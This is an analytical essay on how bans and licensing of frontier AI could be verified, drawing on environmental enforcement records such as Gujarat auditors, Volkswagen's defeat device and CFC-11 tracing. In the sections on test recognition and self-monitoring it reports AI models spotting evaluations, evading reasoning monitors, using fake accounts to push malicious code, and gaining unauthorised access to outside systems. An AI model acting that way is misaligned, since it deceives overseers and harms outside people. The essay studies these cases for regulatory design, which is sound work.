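A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a researcher can often test a better training method on a machine that fits in a cupboard. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that the developers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the first stage of training, and gives the amount of compute the inventors needed, calculated from the original papers.

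About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. MIRI's treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have made at least half of them on hardware that inspectors would not routinely visit. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research takes in practice. He could count only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out most of their failures, and he couldn't examine work at companies that keep their methods secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, total compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. But researchers who couldn't get that many chips might look for ideas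 that need less compute.

Sources also disagree about how much small experiments can achieve. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises research that attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to two advances, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help large models much more than small ones, so someone with eight chips might not realise how valuable such an idea was. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* replies that researchers first found the transformer and two other major advances in tiny experiments.

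Developers can discover an idea with little compute and still need a large cluster to show that it is useful. Inspectors who check the code for larger training runs therefore get a second chance to catch it, unless the developer also has a large hidden cluster.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) has the most thorough list of options. Aaron Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's treaty, describes 28 measures in four groups, divided by target, though he says five of the measures are not verification in the usual sense.

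Eight of the methods are for detecting secret projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first and suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Ten percent of a $2 billion fine would be $200 million, which should compensate an informant for a lost career. Governments could offer asylum to informants from hostile countries and to their families. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring or chip rentals in financial records. Undercover agents could pretend to recruit for a secret laboratory and see who accepted.

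Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Scher considers adding lie detectors. The CIA makes its staff take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He would therefore treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. If a test wrongly failed 5% of honest people, screening 70,000 researchers would put about 3,500 of them under suspicion.

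Twelve measures apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the authority, such as former frontier developers. Auditors could work there full time, much as nuclear inspectors do at American power plants. Researchers might have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. Employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that they know of no forbidden research. Monitoring software could record what employees do on their work computers. The strictest version would make them work in secure rooms without their phones.

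Five measures apply to declared chips, including reviewing training code and data and allowing chips to run only approved models. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. For example, a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data to make the model less able to do AI research.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects, and automated checks to work best for declared organisations. He is unsure how well the whole system would work, mainly because of hidden data centres. He guesses informally that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most researchers obey the law and investors would leave.

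The burden on individual researchers could be heavy. Someone who had done lawful research for years might have to account for every job change, let an AI program read all their code, and answer questions from foreign officials. People with security clearances accept similar conditions, but they choose jobs that require a clearance. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

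Governments could reduce the need for monitoring by paying AI researchers to work on something else. In 1994, the United States, Russia and others set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which is affordable for a group of governments that believed superintelligence could cause human extinction.

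### The fear of a surveillance state

Critics worry that the monitoring would extend beyond researchers. Many of them are thinking of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroyed the civilisation that invented it.

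Suppose someone discovered how to destroy a city with cheap materials that anyone could buy. If one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If police stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining eight would still destroy a city each. Punishment wouldn't deter attackers who were willing to die. Bostrom concludes that surviving such a discovery could require police who could intercept almost anyone before they acted, and global institutions strong enough to make every country cooperate.

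Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general defence against black balls would require.

One critique, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions the assumption that technology must keep advancing. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, fears that mass surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to stop. If it raised the number of potential attackers from one in a million to two, the police would have to stop 99.95% of them, rather than 99.9%, to keep the number who get through the same.

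Ćirković would try to identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. A ban on superintelligence is closer to that idea than to Bostrom's freedom tags, since it aims to stop a dangerous technology from being developed. If the ban worked, nobody would have to monitor the whole population for people who might misuse a superintelligent system.

The ban would still give governments new powers, which they might keep or extend. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments regularly use national security to justify putting state power above individual rights. Its example is encryption, which the US government treated as a weapon and tried for decades to keep from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy on people. US export rules classed encryption as a military technology until 1996.

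*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the hardware controls that would be most effective at enforcing a treaty also provoke the strongest political objections. A government that could switch off any AI chip to stop a dangerous training run could also use that power against a university or a political opponent.

### Are chips any different from medicines?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that talk of a surveillance state is greatly exaggerated. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares Plan A's rules for AI chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them must register and accept inspections, and the pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander finds the rules extremely annoying,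 and they sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned America into a police state.

AI chips should be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer companies make them and hardly anyone needs one at home. Alexander puts the price of an H100 chip at $40,000. He also points out that almost nobody complained about tyranny when the Trump administration introduced bank-style identity checks in January 2026 on some chip buyers and on those buyers' own customers.

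The comparison works well for factories and data centres, but less well for MIRI's treaty as a whole. Drug inspectors count pills, but MIRI's inspectors would also have to find out what researchers were investigating and stop them from publishing some of it. That would intrude much more on free thought and speech.

Plan A would avoid that by making companies publish their training methods, so that no company or country could get too far ahead. But anyone with a hidden cluster could use those methods too, and would need fewer chips as the methods improved. The secrecy MIRI wants would be harder on researchers, but it would help confine monitoring to large sites.

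Supporters of a ban also argue that starting early would keep it narrow. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leading figures at MIRI, says that a ban introduced today "would not need to be particularly invasive" because cutting-edge AI still takes so many specialised chips.

### When the monitoring would have to spread

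That reply is convincing for now, but it gets weaker as training methods improve. A good gaming graphics card might perform 6 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ in a year. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls to a third each year. The card could train an equally capable model in a year after

ln(10²⁶ / (1.9 × 10²¹)) / ln 3 ≈ 10 years

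If the compute needed fell by a factor of nine each year, the wait would be only five years. In practice it would probably be longer, because a single card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently.

A research ban is meant to prevent this. If it slowed progress to a tenth of the threefold rate, the gaming card would take about a century to catch up. Monitoring 70,000 researchers could therefore avoid the need to monitor hundreds of millions of computer owners. But Scher's guess is about how much research effort would fall, and progress might fall less. The researchers who carried on might be the most productive ones, or AI systems might do the research instead.

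*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that a monitoring system would "hopefully" exempt consumer computers, but might not if compute requirements fell very low or advanced models had already spread. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Under Plan A, if production looked likely to grow to about twice its current level, governments could limit sales or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. This wouldn't require searching people's homes, but the computers already there would still work.

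If existing models could do AI research, monitoring would also have to extend to what people ask them. Scher proposes that software scan the requests and answers on all monitored chips. If people sent a billion requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, somebody would have to read 10,000 innocent exchanges a day.

AI companies already scan conversations for dangerous content. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company banned the user's account. A treaty would add a new subject to scan for, and outside inspectors would check that companies were doing it. The change might be small for most users, but they would have good reason to ask what other subjects the government could add.

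Nobody knows how long a narrow monitoring system would remain possible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may not know when they have reached the point of no return, and recommends that they prepare early. Early preparation would allow lighter monitoring, but governments would have to ask the public to accept some of it before the danger is obvious.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

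Engineers are working on ways to show that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several. In one, the operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the code, data and partly trained model for each job. Any change to the files would change the fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the files from it. Inspectors later rerun randomly chosen parts of the job on a small, secure cluster that both sides have examined. The cluster reports only whether the results match the original ones.

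This proves that the declared jobs happened. To look for undeclared jobs, inspectors could use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. If its declared jobs account for 9 × 10²³, the remaining 1.4 × 10²³ is more than MIRI would allow anyone to use for retraining an existing model, so the operator would have to show that the chips had otherwise been idle. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same amount would be little more than 1% of the total, so a small error in the power readings could hide it.

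Scher suggests something similar for research. An AI program would read an organisation's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. The organisation might try to trick the program or show it the wrong code. The program might also make mistakes, or sabotage the inspection if it was badly misaligned.

Such checks protect privacy only if the authority can't secretly change what they look for. A program that searches for forbidden training methods could, with a few edits, search for criticism of the government. To prevent this, any change could require approval from several countries, and outside experts could inspect the program before it ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a similar rule for devices that can switch chips off. Until the technology behind these checks is secure enough, inspections would reveal more than necessary.

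### Inspecting a business without a warrant

The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a firm whose owner had refused to let him in. Such warrants are fairly easy to get, because the agency doesn't need evidence of a violation if it can show that it chose the firm under a neutral inspection plan.

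The US Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a vehicle scrapyard, it required that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, that warrantless inspections be necessary, and that the law limit what inspectors can do. A detailed AI licensing law might meet those conditions, but the Court has been reluctant to add industries to the list.

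In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, which would have made them easier to inspect without a warrant. It struck down a city rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker without risking a penalty. A cloud company's customer list resembles a guest register, so Congress would probably have to let cloud companies challenge a demand for one. Their customers would have less protection, since American courts often let the government obtain records that people have given to a business.

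British law is more permissive. Parliament has given many officials, including health and safety inspectors, the power to enter business premises without a warrant. The challenge inspections in ControlAI's bill would therefore be fairly normal in Britain. Human rights law provides some protection. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to respect for one's home can extend to a company's offices, so a court could ask whether an inspection was proportionate.

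The bill's exemption covers premises used "wholly or mainly" as a private dwelling. Eight H100s need about 8 kilowatts, no more than many electric showers, so a researcher could run them in a spare bedroom. Inspectors couldn't enter the home, and the police would normally need a search warrant based on evidence of a crime. Closing this gap in enforcement would expose millions of homes to inspection to find a handful of researchers.

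Officials could use information they collected under the bill only to carry out its functions or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. They couldn't, for example, search a cloud company's customer list for tax evaders. But the bill sets no deadline for deleting the information, no specific penalty for officials who misuse it, and no independent body to check how they use it. Adding all three would make the restriction much more credible without making secret projects harder to find.

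### What pupils and employees would put up with

Schools and employers collect less information than an intelligence agency does, but they collect it about people they see every day. A school can check whether pupils wrote their own essays by looking through the saved drafts. If 1,000 pupils each write ten essays a year, spending five minutes on each essay would take more than 830 hours, about half of a full-time job.

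Monitoring software is quicker but can reveal much more than cheating. A school district near Philadelphia gave pupils laptops with anti-theft software that secretly took photographs through the cameras, including in pupils' homes. It settled the resulting lawsuits for $610,000 in 2010. A school checking for AI use could find out that a pupil had searched for information about pregnancy or depression. In the EU, exam software that tried to detect cheating by inferring pupils' emotions from their faces could itself be a banned use of AI.

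Employers can usually monitor work computers, within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly considered whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

Employers often have a less intrusive method than recording every keystroke. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records out of public chatbots can scan outgoing text for names and patient numbers. A rule against any use of AI is much harder to enforce this way, because the hospital would have to examine everything its staff wrote. Narrower rules therefore tend to need less surveillance.

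### Would licensing need less?

Licensing would need much of the same monitoring as a ban if governments wanted to be sure that nobody was building powerful AI without a licence. *The Closing Window* argues that the systems needed to slow or steer AI development are largely the same as those needed to halt it. A regulator would still have to know where the chips were and how they were being used. Laws based on liability or company safety reports might not require such monitoring.

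The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would put verifiers inside a few very large companies and leave most of the industry alone. That would involve far less surveillance than a treaty, but the verifiers wouldn't look for secret projects. ControlAI's licensing scheme would include a search for them, though its threshold would be about 100 H100s per site, compared with MIRI's 16. The scheme would also leave most AI research legal, so tens of thousands of academics could keep working without inspectors reading their code.

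Employees of the companies a regulator would license might be watched about as closely under licensing as under a ban. Under licensing, inspectors would test each company's models, read its incident reports and perhaps work in its building for as long as it kept developing AI. Under a ban, the company would have no new frontier models to test, but inspectors would still want to know what its researchers were doing.

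Like the enforcers of a ban, a licensing regulator would have to inspect smaller and smaller sites as training methods improved, in order to keep every model of a given ability under licence.

But a regulator could stop requiring licenses for those models. After several years of experience with licensed models of similar ability, it might conclude that they were safe enough for anyone to build. It could then concentrate on the few companies developing more powerful ones. The enforcers of a ban on superintelligence could likewise stop monitoring models well below the dangerous level, but they could never stop looking for superintelligence itself, no matter how few chips it came to need.

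## Do permits and inspections work? The record of environmental agencies

Environmental agencies do reduce pollution, mostly when they fine offenders and check polluters' figures independently. Researchers have tested this with years of discharge records, satellite readings and two randomised trials in India. But these studies concern harms that outsiders can measure, that recur, and that rivers and cities usually recover from. An AI regulator would face some harms of this kind, but it might have only one chance to prevent others.

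### Fines at American paper mills

Large American paper mills report every month how much organic waste and solid matter they release into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, linked those reports to inspections and penalties at 217 mills between 1988 and 1996. They used a statistical model to estimate how many violations each state's mills would have committed if the regulator had not imposed a fine.

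A single fine cut violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds over the following year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, so managers were evidently watching what happened to other mills. In the second year, the neighbours' violations were still about 27% below their normal level.

Regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. Because $2,700 is very little to a paper mill, mills probably also feared bad publicity and a hostile regulator. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, though there were only 44 of them. An extra inspection helped, but much less than an extra fine.

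Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed this and other research and concluded that enforcement reduces total emissions as well as violations. Most plants already obey the law, and the average mill in the 2005 study released only about 35% of what its permit allowed. Enforcement can still lower emissions at these plants because discharges vary from day to day, which gives a manager who worries about fines a reason to keep well below the limit. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, agree that inspections and penalties deter polluters, but caution that deterrence has limits and regulators need other tools.

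A fine might influence other companies even more in AI than in paper-making, because frontier developers are few and follow each other closely. A regulator could build its reputation by punishing ordinary breaches, such as a late incident report, without waiting for a disaster. It would need much bigger fines, because $48,000 is trivial to a company that spends tens of millions on a single training run. It would also have to act faster. The paper mills' fines came, on average, more than five months after the violation. In that time, an AI company might replace the model with a more powerful one.

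### Cleaner air on monitored days

Measuring soot and dust is expensive because technicians have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory. The EPA therefore lets many monitoring stations sample only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite readings to examine pollution on the other five days.

The air around these stations contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap disappeared when a station closed and did not appear around stations that sampled every day, so the schedule was almost certainly the cause. In counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, the gap was more than 7%. Those counties had the most to lose, since breaking the limit can mean stricter rules for local factories and less federal money for roads. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue a public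 air-quality warning on a monitored day, so local governments may have helped to arrange the improvement.

An error of 1.6% wouldn't make the official readings useless, but an error of 7% could decide whether a county passes. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre and a county measures exactly 15 on monitored days. If the air is 7% cleaner on those days than on the others, the level on the other days is about 16.1. The true average is then 15.9, so the county passes when it should fail.

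Some local governments seem to have skipped measurements altogether. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when the local government was forecasting bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

Daily sampling would cost about $20,000 more per station each year, or $12 million for the roughly 600 stations on the six-day schedule. An AI regulator would have less need to save money by monitoring only on some days, because it would have few frontier developers to watch. It could keep inspectors on site and collect computing records continuously, so that no day went unmonitored. It could also treat any gap in the records as a reason to investigate.

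### Tests that the product can recognise

Continuous monitoring is not enough if the product behaves differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used steering, speed and other signals to detect when the car was in a laboratory emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

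Regulators tested these Volkswagen cars for years without noticing their excess pollution, and more laboratory tests would not have exposed it because the cars would have passed those too. Researchers at West Virginia University found it in 2014 by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval from its new models.

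AI models can also behave differently in tests, even if nobody designed them to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of recognising when it was being tested, according to OpenAI's system card, a technical report on the model. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages of the card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

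The UK's AI Security Institute has run into this problem. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The models could be better trained, or they could be recognising the test.

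More tests of the same kind couldn't settle the disagreement. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of tests and a new one in only 4%. The new model might really be five times safer. Or it might recognise 80% of tests and behave perfectly in those, while misbehaving as often as the old model in the rest:

20% × 20% = 4%

In ordinary use, with no test to recognise, that model would still misbehave 20% of the time.

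To do what the West Virginia researchers did, an AI inspector would study the model's ordinary work, perhaps by reading a random sample of records with customers' names removed. That would catch a model that misbehaved often, as the Volkswagens did by polluting on almost every journey. It would be much less likely to catch a model that misbehaved only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage. Penalties would also help less, because an AI developer may not know that its model cheats, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software did.

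### Auditors chosen by the polluter

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their emissions. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Independent engineers took their own readings and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

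The researchers worked with the state regulator on a trial involving all 473 factories that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of the factories for a new system:

- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
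- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

False passes fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Because the four changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the trial how much each one achieved, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

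The Gujarat result matters for AI because the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers. Daniel King, who supports the Act, expects competition to produce good verifiers, but competition in Gujarat drove the price of an audit below the cost of an honest one. A government-licensed verifier of a huge AI company would have a more valuable business to protect than Gujarat's auditors did, but it would be safer for the regulator to assign the verifiers and pay them from a charge on developers.

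The regulator should also repeat a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. An auditor there who faked ten readings had an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

A verifier who wrote two reports a year on one AI company would have only a 36% chance of a recheck that year. A regulator would have so few companies to cover that it could recheck every report.

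Even randomly assigned monitors can be corrupted. China assigns private firms to run the air-monitoring stations in its cities, apparently without regard to the cities' characteristics. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* looks at cities that then gave the assigned firm other contracts, and finds a clear drop in measured air pollution around the time they signed. The contracts may have led the firms to report lower readings. To prevent this, an AI law could forbid verifiers to do any other paid work for the companies they check.

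### What METR could see at Anthropic

The outside reviews that AI companies allow today fall well short of the Gujarat system. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026). METR took no payment, which removed one conflict of interest, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had only ten business days to test the model itself. Anthropic could also edit the text before METR approved it.

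Anthropic claimed that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In October, three METR researchers reviewed that claim using only the company's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training.

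Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were like a pollution inspector who can read a factory's paperwork but can't take a sample. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

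METR later got much more access. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government inspector could see such evidence and keep it confidential, though the public would still have to trust the inspector.

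Inspectors who have access can still disagree with a company about what the evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two chemists testing the same water sample would rarely disagree about whether it was over the limit. A licence that depended on a threshold like Anthropic's would need to specify the test, the cutoff score and who makes the final decision.

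Criticism can still have some effect when the critic has no legal powers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, it found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. A regulator could require such a revision.

### Where to send the inspectors

More inspections don't necessarily reduce pollution much. In another trial with an Indian regulator, researchers doubled the inspection rate at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

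The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Half of the factories normally received less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

Suppose a well-targeted inspection prevents three tonnes of pollution and a random one prevents one tonne. An agency that makes 100 well-targeted inspections prevents 300 tonnes. If it adds 100 random inspections, it prevents 400 tonnes, so doubling the number of inspections prevents only a third more pollution.

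An AI regulator could visit every known frontier developer, so it would need to choose which sites to inspect mainly when looking for secret projects. Using tips, chip sales and electricity records would work much better than picking sites at random. But the Indian regulator's information was poor even after years of experience, and a new AI regulator would start with less.

The Supreme Court's requirement that inspection plans be neutral could also limit an AI regulator's choice of whom to inspect. Shimshack and Ward point out that the requirement made the EPA select mills by factors such as location and the time since the last visit, unless it had specific evidence of a violation. An AI licensing law could help by defining the evidence that justifies an extra visit, such as a failed test or an unexplained rise in computing use.

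### When companies monitor themselves

American paper mills seem to have reported their own pollution fairly honestly. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between what mills reported when an inspector visited and what they reported at other times. Employees have little to gain by lying, because they can go to prison for falsifying the figures, while the company pays the fine for an ordinary violation.

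England's water companies have a worse record. They have taken the official samples of their own treated sewage for more than a decade. In 2019 Ofwat, the industry's financial regulator, found that Southern Water had manipulated its sampling for years. Staff sometimes removed sewage by tanker so that there was nothing to sample when a test was due. The company agreed to pay £126 million, mostly as rebates to customers. In 2021 a court fined it another £90 million for nearly 7,000 illegal discharges.

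Water companies' own samples have generally shown close to 99% compliance with the limits on treated sewage. Yet the Environment Agency carried out more than 4,600 inspections in 2024–25 and found almost a quarter of the sites in breach of their permits. Those inspections covered many other conditions, such as maintenance and record-keeping, so the samples may still have been accurate. But an agency that had looked only at the samples would have missed most of the problems. Serious pollution incidents rose from 47 in 2023 to 75 in 2024.

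The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets courts imprison executives for up to two years for obstructing an investigation. It also lets Ofwat ban bonuses at companies that perform badly, and allows the Environment Agency to recover more of its enforcement costs from the industry. In July 2025 the government announced that it would replace self-monitoring with a more transparent system, "open monitoring". A policy paper in January 2026 added plans for regular checks on companies' pipes and treatment works. It is too early to know whether these reforms will make rivers cleaner.

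AI companies also do most of their own monitoring, and they can miss serious incidents even when they are looking for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search overlooked some records. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside review therefore helped uncover the missed incident.

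Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Few regulators could have done that without the company's help, so self-monitoring would remain essential even with inspectors on site. According to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its routine checks by classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

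Victims may also learn of an incident months after it happens. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A reporting deadline like the 24 hours in American water permits would help, but it would run only from the time the developer learned of the incident, so a developer that rarely checked its records would have little to report. The licence would therefore have to require regular checks, such as a daily scan of everything the developer's AI agents had done on the internet. It could also require the developer to warn the victim directly, so that a hospital or government department didn't have to wait to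 hear from the regulator.

### Fewer inspectors in America, more in England

The EPA had 16,155 employees in January 2025. That July, it announced cuts that would reduce its staff by 23%, to 12,448. Its inspections had already fallen from 19,000 in the 2011 financial year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, to about 8,500 in 2024. State agencies do many more inspections than the EPA, so the national decline may be smaller.

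In England, by contrast, the Environment Agency planned to raise its inspections of water companies from 4,000 in 2024–25 to 10,000 the following year, and to hire up to 500 more people for the work. The difference shows how much the strength of a permit system depends on the government of the day.

Cuts can weaken deterrence quickly. Among the paper mills, a fine's effect on other mills fell by more than half by the second year, so an agency that stopped imposing fines could not rely on its reputation for long. An AI regulator would need far fewer inspectors than the EPA, but losing even ten specialists could leave it unable to repeat a developer's tests.

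### The banned gas over eastern China

An environmental agency can sometimes find a polluter that never applied for a permit. One of the best examples concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Governments agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010 because it destroys the ozone layer.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, which suggested that somebody was making the gas again.

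*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan, combined with computer models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Meanwhile, 18 Chinese companies had told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they were using the gas. China took action against producers and users, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to their earlier level.

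The scientists didn't need China's permission to measure the air in neighbouring countries, and they found a breach that no government had reported. But finding the source took them about six years, and they could account for only about half of the global increase because many other parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough.

A forbidden training run releases nothing like CFC-11 that would reveal it. A data centre gives off the same heat whether its chips are training a banned model or serving a lawful one. A hidden site might also need only a month, while the CFC-11 factories kept polluting for years, which gave scientists time to collect more data. The ozone layer could continue to recover once the factories stopped, but closing a data centre would not retrieve a model that someone had already copied.

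The more useful lesson from CFC-11 may be to combine different kinds of evidence. Air measurements showed which region the emissions came from, and people in the industry explained what was happening there. Investigators enforcing an AI ban could similarly use satellite images or chip records to choose an area, then look for employees and suppliers willing to talk.

### When one breach is too many

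Cutting violations by two-thirds is an excellent result for a river. It may not be enough for AI. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance per year of a breach that causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If fines and inspections reduced each company's yearly risk by two-thirds, the chance over ten years would still be about 28%.

Anthropic assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and a regulator should do the same. Fraud, data leaks and break-ins by AI agents are fairly similar to pollution in that they happen repeatedly, they leave victims or records, and most victims recover. For these harms, the environmental record is good evidence for fines, unannounced checks and auditors assigned by the regulator. The fines would have to be large relative to the company's gains, and inspectors would need to see how models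 behave in ordinary use.

The same studies provide very little evidence about preventing a rare catastrophe, because none of them measured that. A regulator could investigate near misses, as aviation investigators do. For example, it could investigate the Medicare breach as thoroughly as if the agent had destroyed every record in the portal. Investigating near misses would give the regulator more cases to learn from and more chances to show companies that it was serious.

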